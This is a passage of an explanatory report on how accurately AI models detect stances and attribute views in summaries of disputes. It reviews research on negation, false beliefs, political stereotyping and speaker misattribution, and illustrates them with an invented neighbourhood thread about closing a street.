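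In 61% of the errors, the model ignored the context of the conversation. In one thread about "super male" babies (boys with an extra Y chromosome), the stance target was disgust towards them. A user argued that it was unfair to label these children as bad. When someone praised the comment, the user answered, "Exactly, humans are just herd animals." The model labelled this reply as favouring the disgust, which contradicts the user's comment two messages earlier.

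In 48%, the model misunderstood the target or lost track of it. One target was the claim that parents should check their children's homework. A user complained that teachers were pushing their work onto parents, and another replied angrily that people who have children shouldn't expect teachers to raise them. The second user supports the claim, but the angry tone apparently led the model to answer "against".

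The third type, at 29%, was over-reasoning, in which the model reads too much into slight clues and so produces imputed implications. In the researchers' example, a user explained why some couples would keep a "super male" baby, and the model took this to mean that the user personally opposed the disgust. The annotators chose "neutral", though the message is sympathetic enough to make that label debatable.

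Sarcasm accounted for 21%. In a thread about whether to ask an older child before having a second, one user wrote that parents should just keep having children and ignore the first one. The model read this mockery literally and recorded that the user opposed asking.

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* reports September 2026 scores for much better models on the same test. Without any training for the task, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.4. Both had step-by-step reasoning switched off and received many items per request, so they might do better under other conditions.

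The errors had also changed. GPT-5.6 got 655 of the 2,584 items wrong, but it confused "favor" with "against" in only 35 cases, about 1% of the whole test. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 101 cases and the specialized model Jev in 373. All of GPT-5.6's other errors involved the neutral label. It either attributed a stance to someone who hadn't expressed one or missed a stance that someone had expressed. The published counts combine these two kinds of error, so they don't show how often each occurred.

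So full reversals may now be fairly rare in the strongest models, at least when the model is given the exact target. But Ben's case is harder than average. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 when the target was a noun phrase such as "electric vehicles" and 70.7 when it was a whole claim. All five models compared showed a similar gap. The paper suggests this is because claims often contain negations or conditions, and "closing the street before the bus route moves" contains a condition.

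More context doesn't always help. Niu and colleagues tested ten older methods, and all ten improved by roughly three to five points when given the earlier conversation. But Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All or None*, found that whole conversations could make small language models less accurate. On comments about Tesla, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 67% with only the final message to 50% with the entire conversation, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 40% to 59%.

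Xiang's team therefore selects which earlier messages to include as context. Their program starts from the final message and moves back through the replies one at a time. It extracts each earlier message's statements about the target and notes whether later statements support or oppose them. It keeps the message only if including it does not increase the model's uncertainty about its answer. The team measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability across several labels and low when it strongly favours one. The search stops once uncertainty is low enough. On the Tesla comments, this method raised Qwen2.5-14B's score to 74%.

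The results are good, but the rule favors messages that support the model's initial guess over messages that conflict with it. Suppose Dev first writes that he is undecided and later makes his joke about flying ambulances. A model reading only the joke might be confident that he opposes the closure. Adding his earlier message would make the model less confident, so the program could discard the one message that states his position.

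### How argument mining works

We can know that Ben objects to the timing without knowing why. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) divides the search for reasons into four steps. Software cuts the text into passages, labels each as a claim or a premise (a reason), identifies which passages are connected, and classifies each connection as support or attack.

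Suppose Ben adds, "The bus route has to move first. Otherwise my mother can't get to the clinic." The first sentence is a claim, and the second is a premise that supports it. Amara answers, "The number 12 already stops outside the clinic." Her sentence attacks Ben's premise but not his claim, which he could have other reasons for. The summary "Amara opposes moving the bus route first" would present an attack on one reason as opposition to the conclusion.

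The steps differ a lot in difficulty. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models could tell which side an argument takes. GPT-5.2 got 91.9% right on Args.me, a collection from debate websites, and 78.0% on UKP, which consists of sentences about eight controversial topics. The two collections differ in several ways, including that UKP has a third option, "no argument". As with stance, part of the difficulty seems to be recognizing when a sentence doesn't take a side.

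The researchers found that the models they tested all struggled with implicit criticism, complicated arguments and matching an argument to the specific claim it was about. Their answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Asking the same question in four ways and choosing the answer by vote helped, as did using estimates of the model's certainty, typically by two to eight percentage points. A developer could do the same for attributed claims, at about four times the cost.

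Scores fall sharply when the software has to find the arguments itself. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. DeepSeek-R1-32B, an older open model, had an average macro-F1 of only 0.35 on the mining tasks when it received instructions but no examples. Strict marking accounts for some of this. When a task requires dividing a document into passages, a passage counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' passage exactly, so one extra word makes it wrong, even if a reader of a summary wouldn't care about the difference.

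Even so, *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) also identifies finding the passages as the main bottleneck. When the system didn't have to find them, its F1 on AbstRCT, a set of abstracts from medical trials, was 51.5 for detecting connections and 46.2 for classifying them. Both scores beat the previous best but are low for texts whose authors were presumably trying to be clear.

For debates, the first steps of argument mining may be unnecessary, and comparing whole statements may be enough. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) does this with speeches from the European Parliament. It classifies pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither, and an argument can respond only to earlier ones. Three experts in EU politics labelled 481 pairs, and large reasoning models with no special training did better on them than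 smaller models trained for the task. This is encouraging for summarizers, which already run on large general models.

### Crediting a claim to the wrong person

A summary of a dispute has to show who holds each claim. This isn't always the person who wrote it, because people also write down claims that they reject, grant for the sake of argument or merely imagine. Argument-mining tests mostly treat a claim as belonging to whoever wrote the message, and none of the 46 tasks in *ArgBench* involves working out who holds a claim.

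| Ben writes | Careless attribution | Accurate attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Chloe says I only want to keep driving. Rubbish." | Ben only wants to keep driving. | Chloe says this about Ben, who rejects it. |
| "Granted, it would be quieter. The buses still come first." | Ben argues for the closure because it would be quieter. | Ben concedes that it would be quieter but wants the buses dealt with first. |
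| "If the bus route had moved, I'd be out there painting the signs." | Ben supports closing the street now. | Ben would support the closure if the bus route had moved. |

Argument mining can cause the second error in its first step. If the software splits Ben's message at the full stop, "it would be quieter" becomes a separate passage that looks like a reason for the closure and is attributed to Ben. To identify it as a concession, the software needs the word "Granted" and the following sentence.

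Researchers have given quotation more attention. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) describes a program that marks which words in a sentence report what somebody said and which identify the speaker. In one example, the writer cites environmental scientists for the claim that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%. The writer agrees with the scientists and uses their authority as support. According to the paper, reported speech usually contributes to an argument in this way, through what the quoted person said.

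People in a quarrel often quote each other to disagree, so a program that has learned mostly from friendly quotations might attribute Chloe's accusation to Ben when he quotes it. A summary needs to report both who originally said the words and what the person quoting them thinks of them.

Sometimes there is no identifiable speaker. In *DirectQuote* (2021), a dataset of quotations in news articles, annotators link each quotation to a name or pronoun, or else mark it "none". A vague source such as "many" doesn't count as a speaker. Summarizers could do the same. If Ben writes "People keep saying the shops will close", it is better to report that he mentions this worry than to guess which neighbour has it.

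These two papers predate current chatbots, which surely handle simple quotations better than the programs of 2020 did. It's hard to tell from the newer benchmarks how much better, because they don't count errors on quotations, concessions and hypotheticals separately.

### From labelled messages to a finished summary

GPT-5.6 had an accuracy of 75% on ZS-CSD, but the share of wrong claims in its summaries could be lower than 25%. Someone who opposes a plan may say so in ten messages, and a summarizer that misreads two of them can still report the right position. A summary also tends to cover the main positions, which people usually state more clearly than their passing remarks.

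A whole summary could also be more likely to contain an error than any single claim in it. If a summary makes ten attributed claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A single wrong claim may start a new argument if the person it names reads the summary.

Stance tests also omit part of a summarizer's work. In these tests, the model is given a target and judges the stance of one message toward it, usually the latest message. A summarizer must identify the questions in dispute, find everything each person wrote about them and give precedence to later corrections. It can also leave someone out altogether, which no message-level score would detect.

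The correct answers in these tests come from annotators, too. In *ZS-CSD*, at least two people labelled each item and experts settled disagreements. Agreement was high (kappa 0.83), but annotators can agree with each other and still misread a stranger's sarcasm. They worked from the conversation alone, and only the writer could have confirmed what the message meant.

A correct label can still lead to a false summary. A model might correctly label Ben "against" closing the street before the bus route moves, but a short summary of his view may leave out the bus route and say only that he is against closing the street.

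## Tests of whether models respect a denial or an unexpected view

If Ben mentions in the thread that he drives to work, a model that associates drivers with opposition to street closures may predict that he opposes this one, whatever he goes on to write. To test whether such predictions override people's words, researchers have built cases where the two conflict, using questions containing "not", factually wrong beliefs, and opinions that don't fit the speaker's group.

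### Questions containing "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of questions that differed only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the negated question. They took questions from six existing collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After discarding ungrammatical or ambiguous results, they had 105,048 pairs. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it answered the negated question differently.

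The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When the models changed their answer, the new answer was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

Some of these errors may come from treating the "not" as a typing mistake rather than from failing to comprehend it. Hardly anyone asks what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model might answer the more usual question instead. But a summarizer that treats Ben's "not against" as a slip, because drivers are usually against, still misrepresents his view.

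The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Models also tended to give a stock answer to negated questions. If a model's stock answer is Paris, it will do well when the question is about Spain and badly when it is about France.

### Why the original answer survives

In a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next word. Neurons then help raise or lower the scores of particular words. Yoon's team copied internal values from one version of a question into the other to see which of these components mattered.

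They found that adding "not" makes some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city, and certain neurons promote a particular alternative, such as Paris. The model never reliably rules out Madrid and then chooses from the remaining answers. It makes Madrid less likely and another answer more likely, and if the change is too small, it still answers Madrid. In Gemma 3-12B, the open model they studied most closely, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it still gave the excluded answer.

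Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a somewhat different explanation a few months earlier, in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two endings each model scored higher. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one, about what guessing would give. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds towards the correct ending in at least 95% of pairs.

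So these models detect the "not", but it doesn't affect their output enough. Zhou's team attributes this to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the negation. Disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 51% to 68%, though the 68% is slightly inflated because it comes from the starting layer that worked best.

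The two papers also disagree about how models handle a denial. Zhou and colleagues find that the model mostly builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours the right endings, but a separate shortcut outweighs it. Yoon and colleagues say the correction itself can be too weak. Both could be right, since the two teams used different prompts and mostly different models.

### Training a stronger correction

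Yoon's team used its explanation to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that "not" already causes in these scores and enlarges it:

target scores = original scores + β × (scores with "not" − original scores)

The program chooses the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts some alternative ahead of the original answer by a set fraction of the original lead. Here is an invented example in which that fraction is one half:

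| | Without "not" | With "not" | Target (β = 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Paris | 4 | 6 | 8.5 |

Madrid originally leads Paris by 6, and it still leads by 2 after the negation. The target puts Paris ahead by 3, half of the original lead, so a more confident original answer would require a larger reversal. Engineers then train the model to match the target, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

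The researchers used ALiT to train Gemma 3-12B on one of the six collections. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on that collection and from 47% to 85% on the other five, with almost no loss of general ability. Standard methods did worse overall. Fine-tuning on example answers also changed most answers, but the model reused a small set of replies. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, changed nearly every answer, but about half of the new ones were the wrong kind of thing. ALiT worked poorly when the answer to avoid was also the stock answer, raising the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%.

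A summarizer would need a different training target, because this test accepts any new answer of the right kind. That is fine for capital cities, but if Ben writes "I'm not against closing the street", the obvious alternative to "Ben opposes it" is "Ben supports it", and he didn't say that either. A model trained this way might stop reversing what people said and start attributing to them views they only seemed to imply.

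### Would this happen in a dispute?

These questions are short and odd, and none of them involves a person denying something. The result would apply to summaries of disputes only if a model's expectation about a person worked like its confidence in a fact. That expectation would also have to influence the summary even when the model is given a long thread containing the person's own words, which it can copy.

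Giving a model the relevant text doesn't solve the problem by itself. Two of Yoon's six collections are about invented people, so the model has to rely on supporting text instead of memory. One question asks who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 61% of the time on one of these collections and 68% on the other.

Stance tests, however, are much closer to what a summarizer does, and in those GPT-5.6 confused "favor" with "against" on only about 1% of messages. Summaries therefore probably reverse someone's position far less often than the negation results suggest. The finding about confidence is more likely to apply to summaries, which is a reason to test denials that go against the model's strong expectations, such as a driver saying they don't mind a closure.

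### Beliefs that are factually wrong

A model may also override what someone says because it has learned that the claim is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. Its benchmark, KaBLE, includes prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

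The team later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about that work, models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6% for these newer models, compared with 15.5% for older ones.

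The result for Mary is encouraging because a summarizer describes other people. But participants in a thread write "I believe", and the summarizer has to turn that into "Ben believes", so it isn't clear which of the two figures better predicts performance on that task.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten open models with 18 expressions of belief or doubt. They also tried adding an instruction that the model's job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes:

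| The user's words | X is true | X is true, with instruction | X is false | X is false, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe" and three similar phrases | 86.2% | 94.5% | 48.3% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 83.2% | 89.1% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 54.4% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 80.6% |

The last row is the closest to a denial. When users said they seriously doubted something true, the models confirmed the doubt only 54% of the time. The gap between true and false beliefs remained when the researchers moved "Yes" to other positions, so the order of the answer options doesn't explain it.

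The models' written reasoning suggests that they erred by checking whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it, which they did in 43% of a sample. When X was false, they answered correctly in 25% of those attempts and 76% of the rest. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3-12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the user didn't suppose it.

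The five largest models did well on false claims when users described themselves as up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when users said they were 100% confident. This is a problem for heated threads, where few people express doubt.

The models also differed widely. On false claims stated with "I believe", Gemma 3-27B was right 97% of the time and Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B only 33%. With the instruction, their scores rose to 100% and 96%, so a developer can bring out much of the models' existing ability with one sentence in the prompt. But Nguyen and Salim tested only single exchanges and didn't test the leading closed models.

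A summary can correct a mistaken belief, as with the councillor's vote, but it must keep the correction separate from the belief. If Ben writes that no bus stops outside the clinic, but the timetable lists a stop there for the number 12, it would be wrong to write "Ben acknowledges that the number 12 stops there."

### Filling in views from a person's group

Models can guess people's politics fairly well from what they write about other topics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B label users of Debate.org and Reddit as Republican or Democrat. From Reddit comments on non-political topics, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 80 when the researchers relied on its most confident guesses for each user, compared with about 50 for random guessing. Posts about religion, economics or health revealed more about users'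 politics than posts about music or films.

The Reddit users were easier than average to classify because Lee and colleagues had picked people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The test also had only two labels, so it couldn't record mixed views.

A model's guess about someone's party is harmless if it stays out of the summary, but the model may go on to fill in the rest of that party's opinions, and models exaggerate how well those opinions fit together. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of where each party stood with voters' own positions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Voters had placed themselves on scales, for example from 1 for government health insurance to 7 for private insurance.

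The researchers measured exaggeration with a number, γ. For the party with the higher average:

estimate = (1 + γ) × own party's average − γ × other party's average

A γ of zero means the estimate is exact. People who answered the same question as the models had an average γ of 0.44. If Republicans actually averaged 5 on a scale and Democrats averaged 3, that γ would put the estimate for Republicans at about 5.9. GPT-4's γ was 0.89, which would put the estimate at about 6.8, almost at the end of the scale.

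Part of this gap could come from the question's wording. It asked about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and politicians may well hold stronger views than their voters. That doesn't explain why the models' estimates went further than people's. γ also varied a lot from topic to topic, and these are old models. Asking the models to give reasons, or warning them about stereotyping, reduced another measure of exaggeration in most cases but didn't remove the problem.

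Newer models still do something similar when they play survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the strongest effect in GPT-6.1-Sol. In its answers, the gap between the parties was 2.2 times as wide as among real respondents, and the spread of opinion within each party was only 41% as wide. The model answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made the answers more uniform.

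In these simulations, the model knows only a person's demographic profile, whereas a summarizer has the person's words. Evidence that group labels change how models treat the same words is more limited. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how models read posts by Spanish party leaders, cites work by Vallejo Vera and Driggers in which a party label changed the sentiment that models assigned to identical statements.

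*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a starker case from an experiment by Germani and Spitale. A model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when no source was named, but zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The experiment measured how far the model agreed with the statement, not how it reported the speaker's view, so this isn't an example of misattribution. It does show a model judging a statement by what it assumed people of the speaker's nationality believe, even though the statement plainly contradicted that assumption.

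### Why a good guess misreports people with mixed views

Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers in a town oppose closing the street, that 80 oppose higher parking charges, and that the two opinions are unrelated:

| | Oppose higher charges | Don't oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the closure | 64 | 16 |
| Don't oppose the closure | 16 | 4 |

If a model assumes that every driver opposes both measures, it gets 160 of its 200 guesses right. That 80% accuracy is the best anyone could do knowing only that these people drive. But the model assigns 36 drivers at least one view they don't hold, including all 32 who oppose only one measure. With five such questions, it would be right on every question for only 33 of the 100 drivers. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true number would be somewhat higher, though not as high as among the models' simulated respondents.

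The errors all affect people whose views differ from their group's, and those are the views for which a reader most needs the summary. If a driver has written only about parking, the correct entry for their view of the closure is "not stated".

Models should be allowed some expectations about a writer, which help human readers too when a message is ambiguous. But an exaggerated expectation can outweigh a plain statement. Suppose that 2% of people who oppose the closure would write "I'm not against closing the street", perhaps to sound reasonable, and that 40% of everyone else would write it. If 80% of drivers are opponents, then out of 1,000 drivers, 16 opponents and 80 others would write the sentence, so a driver who writes it has a one-in-six chance of being an opponent. If a model behaves as if 99% of drivers were opponents, the same calculation gives about 20 opponents and four others,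 which raises the chance to about five in six.

This calculation shows how stereotyping could undo a denial even in a model that reads the sentence correctly, though language models don't calculate this explicitly. The one-in-six chance wouldn't justify reporting Ben as an opponent, because a summary reports what he said.

### How to test denials in a thread

FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, uses a suitable setting, a conversation that people join and leave. But it tests whether models can track who knows what, not whether they respect a denial or an unexpected view. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reruns a sample of it on more recent models. GPT-5.5 got every question about who knows what right in 67% of scenarios, compared with 87.5% for people. GPT-4 scored 12% in 2023. The models did better when asked what one person believed than when asked to list everybody who knew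 something, which is closer to a summarizer's task.

GPT-5.5 sometimes left people off the list because they hadn't explicitly said they knew. This is an error in FANToM, but such caution would often be welcome in a summary of a quarrel.

A direct test of denials would use several versions of the same thread with one detail changed. Ben's denial would stay the same, but he would mention driving to work in one version and cycling in another. If summaries of the driving version list him as an opponent more often, the model must be associating drivers with opposition. Comparing versions with and without the denial would show how much it affects the summary, and moving Chloe's accusation after it would show whether the model favors the last speaker.

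The test also needs threads in which Ben says he opposes the closure. Otherwise, a summarizer that described everyone as undecided would get a perfect score. Researchers should ask the model direct questions and also have it write a full summary, because when Ben is undecided, a model might answer "Does Ben oppose the closure?" correctly and still write a summary that says he opposes it.

People should write at least some of the threads and confirm what they meant. In one FANToM scenario, a character greets Nina as though she were Elena, and the official answer about his beliefs is debatable. If the participants were real, researchers could ask them what they believed.

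Strong models may make this mistake rarely, so a test may need many summaries to measure it. If summaries misreport the cycling Ben 2% of the time and the driving Ben 4% of the time, researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent summaries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The summaries would also need to cover many different threads, because results from a single thread would reveal little about other disputes.

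## Error counts in AI summaries of conversations and debates

The closest thing to such a test so far seems to be a handful of studies that compare whole AI summaries with the original conversations. Few of those conversations are quarrels. Some of the studies count false claims about what people said, while others count only what the summaries left out.

### Errors that people marked by hand

Ramnath and colleagues took 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant and had one model, Llama-3.3-70B, summarize them all. Two trained annotators then checked each summary for ten kinds of error. Five kinds concern speakers and turns. The examples come from a chat in which the assistant reads out a steak recipe and the human says it sounds "very yummy":

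| Error | Example in a summary |
|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | The human's "yummy" comes after a question that the assistant asked later |
| Missed turn | The assistant's last question is missing |
| Speaker misattribution | The assistant found the recipe yummy |
| Speaker identity bias | The human said "she" liked it |
| Viewpoint distortion | The assistant began looking up a recipe (it only said so) |

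The other five concern the content of a turn, such as a changed meaning, an invented remark or a missing detail.

The researchers found at least one unsupported or altered element in 70.3% of the summaries. They counted viewpoint distortion separately and found it in 20.8%. These figures mostly concern false claims, but 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one turn.

A minority of the false claims involved confusing the speakers. Errors within a turn affected 62% of the summaries, and errors about speakers or the order of turns affected 24%. At most about a quarter of the summaries mixed up who said what, because the 24% also includes wrongly ordered turns.

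It's hard to say whether a dispute would produce more errors or fewer. These chats had only two parties, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who have very different roles and rarely argue. Telling apart two people in a dispute, such as Ben and Dev, should be harder. But Llama-3.3-70B is an old model by now, and the annotators were strict. A typical error also affected only one sentence of a summary, and the summaries averaged about four sentences.

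Knowing where each type of error tends to occur helps anyone checking a summary by hand. Viewpoint distortions clustered at the start, because people often open by explaining why they are asking and the summary reports the explanation as fact. Invented remarks and explanations clustered at the end, where the model tended to add a closing comment. Speaker mix-ups mostly occurred in the middle.

Ramnath's team also tested whether four AI models could find the errors. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a model flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Guessing would score about 50%.

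| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Missed turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |

Even a judge that is right 73% of the time can raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of 100 summaries mix up the speakers, and the judge is equally accurate on faulty and sound ones, it would flag about seven of the ten faulty summaries and 24 of the 90 sound ones.

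The "changed meaning" row is the most worrying for disputes, because turning Ben's "not against" into "against" would be such an error. All four judges performed close to chance on this row. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes that the annotators marked as errors, which seems likely for small exaggerations. A judge might do much better on a plain reversal, but the category doesn't separate reversals from other changes in meaning. Newer models may also do better.

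*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) reported that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, often added plausible inferences that the conversation didn't fully support. Older summarizers had not done this, so the researchers created a new category for these errors, "Contextual Inference". The automatic error detectors of the time struggled to find them.

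### John, Paul and Ringo

Marking errors by hand is slow, so most researchers use automatic scores. Cunningham and colleagues use a short invented debate to show how badly the standard scores handle disagreement. In the debate, John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries instead.

The researchers scored four summaries of this debate with two common measures. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with the source. BERTScore compares words by meaning, using a list of numbers that a language model produces for each word. Both normally range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

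| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 |

Both measures give the accurate paraphrase the lowest score. Swapping John's and Paul's opinions keeps nearly all the words and topics of the debate, so BERTScore falls only slightly, although ROUGE-2 drops by about a third. A developer who used these scores to choose a summarizer could pick one that copies the speakers' wording but attributes it to the wrong people.

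The remedy is to score each speaker separately. A second language model receives only the summary and a speaker's name, and lists the issues, position, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person. BERTScore measures how closely this reconstruction matches what the person originally said, and the final score is the average over all speakers. If the summary attributes John's view to Paul, the reconstruction for John will no longer match what John said.

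| Summary | Whole-summary score | Speaker-by-speaker score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Faithfully rewording all three people's opinions now scores higher than reversing two of them, but only by 0.56 to 0.50. In a real debate, a summarizer that paraphrases freely could easily score below one that keeps the original wording but sometimes reverses a view.

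The method also penalizes reversing a speaker's opinion less than omitting it. Suppose each speaker scores 0.77 in the faithful summary. If a summary leaves out Ringo, he scores zero and the average falls to 0.51, as in the table. The reversed summary averages 0.50, so if Ringo still scores 0.77, John and Paul must score about 0.37 each. Each still gets about half the faithful score, apparently because the reconstruction is still about doughnuts, money and the proposal.

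To check the reconstruction step, Cunningham and his co-authors had three experts judge the output for 30 speakers, and the experts found 96% of the reconstructions accurate. Using four different models for the reconstruction also produced similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74. This shows that the second model reads the summary correctly. Accurate reconstruction doesn't fix BERTScore's weakness with opposites, which affects the later comparison.

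### Who gets left out of a parliamentary debate

The researchers applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They needed official translations of the transcripts, which the Parliament later stopped publishing, so they used debates from 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries.

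When a model summarized a whole debate in one go, how well it represented each speaker depended heavily on speaking order. The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured speakers at the end and left out many of those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 came closest to representing all speakers equally.

To reduce the bias, the researchers added an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers. It had no significant effect on the bias in any of the five models, and it made GPT-5's results worse overall. By the study's regression formula, someone speaking halfway through a debate would score 0.42 without the instruction and 0.28 with it. One guess is that GPT-5 responded by covering everyone too briefly.

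Breaking the task into steps worked better. The model first summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations). It then gathers all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on, and finally combines these into a summary of the debate. The table gives the scores that the regression formula predicts for the first, middle and last speaker:

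| Model | In one go: first, middle, last | In steps: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The scores become more even, but much of this comes from a drop in the first speaker's score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the middle speaker's score rises less than the first speaker's falls. The choice of model also matters more than the method. GPT-5 working in one go represents the middle speaker better than any of the other models working in steps.

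Skipping the intermediate step and going straight from speech summaries to a debate summary backfired with the small models. For Phi-4, the formula predicts 0.55 for the last speaker and still only 0.08 for the middle one.

Another reason to be careful about using this method on a heated thread is that a message may not make sense alone, as a speech in Parliament usually does. A model that summarizes each message separately can't tell what Dev's "Exactly!" refers to, or that Ben's "I don't want that at all" answers Chloe's accusation. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which summarizing in stages improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text tested. They credit their better results to headings that suit political debate. Summarizing each person's messages together with the ones they answer would probably be safer for a thread.

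### Differences by language and party

The summaries were worse at representing speakers of languages with less text online, and summarizing in steps didn't reliably help. The gap remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. The Parliament often translated through a third language, so some meaning may have been lost before any AI was involved.

Part of the gap may not be real, though. The researchers used software to compare each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and that software works less well in less common languages. They also had few speeches in those languages. The effect of speaking order was consistently larger.

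Summaries by the Claude models also represented left-of-centre groups better than others, as did Phi-4's once the step-by-step method had led it to ignore fewer people. To find out why, the researchers split BERTScore into recall, which measures how much of a speech the summary includes, and precision, which measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker the speech supports. The left-of-centre advantage was mainly in recall, so the models left out more of what other politicians said, but there is little sign that they distorted it more.

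That is reasonable evidence of biased omission. It is weaker evidence that misattribution was evenly spread, because precision also fails to detect reversed positions. A summary that says a conservative supported a tax she opposed would still share most of its vocabulary with her speech. The researchers also gave a perfect precision score to speakers whom a summary omitted, since it said nothing false about them, so a model can raise its precision by omitting people.

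### Both sides of a phone call

Companies use AI to summarize millions of customer-service calls. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) introduce a method called BlindSpot and use it to compare 2,500 real calls with summaries of them by 20 models. A language model labels every turn of the call and every statement in the summary along 15 dimensions, such as topic, speaker and sentiment, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels.

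Speaker coverage averaged 98%, meaning that the summaries nearly always included something from both the customer and the agent. Coverage doesn't measure whether statements were attributed to the right person, so this result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that models can reliably attribute statements. A summary that credited the customer with the agent's promise and the agent with the customer's complaint would still have 100% coverage. The result shows only that the summaries rarely left out a speaker, which is easy to avoid because a call has only two sides and omitting one would be a glaring mistake.

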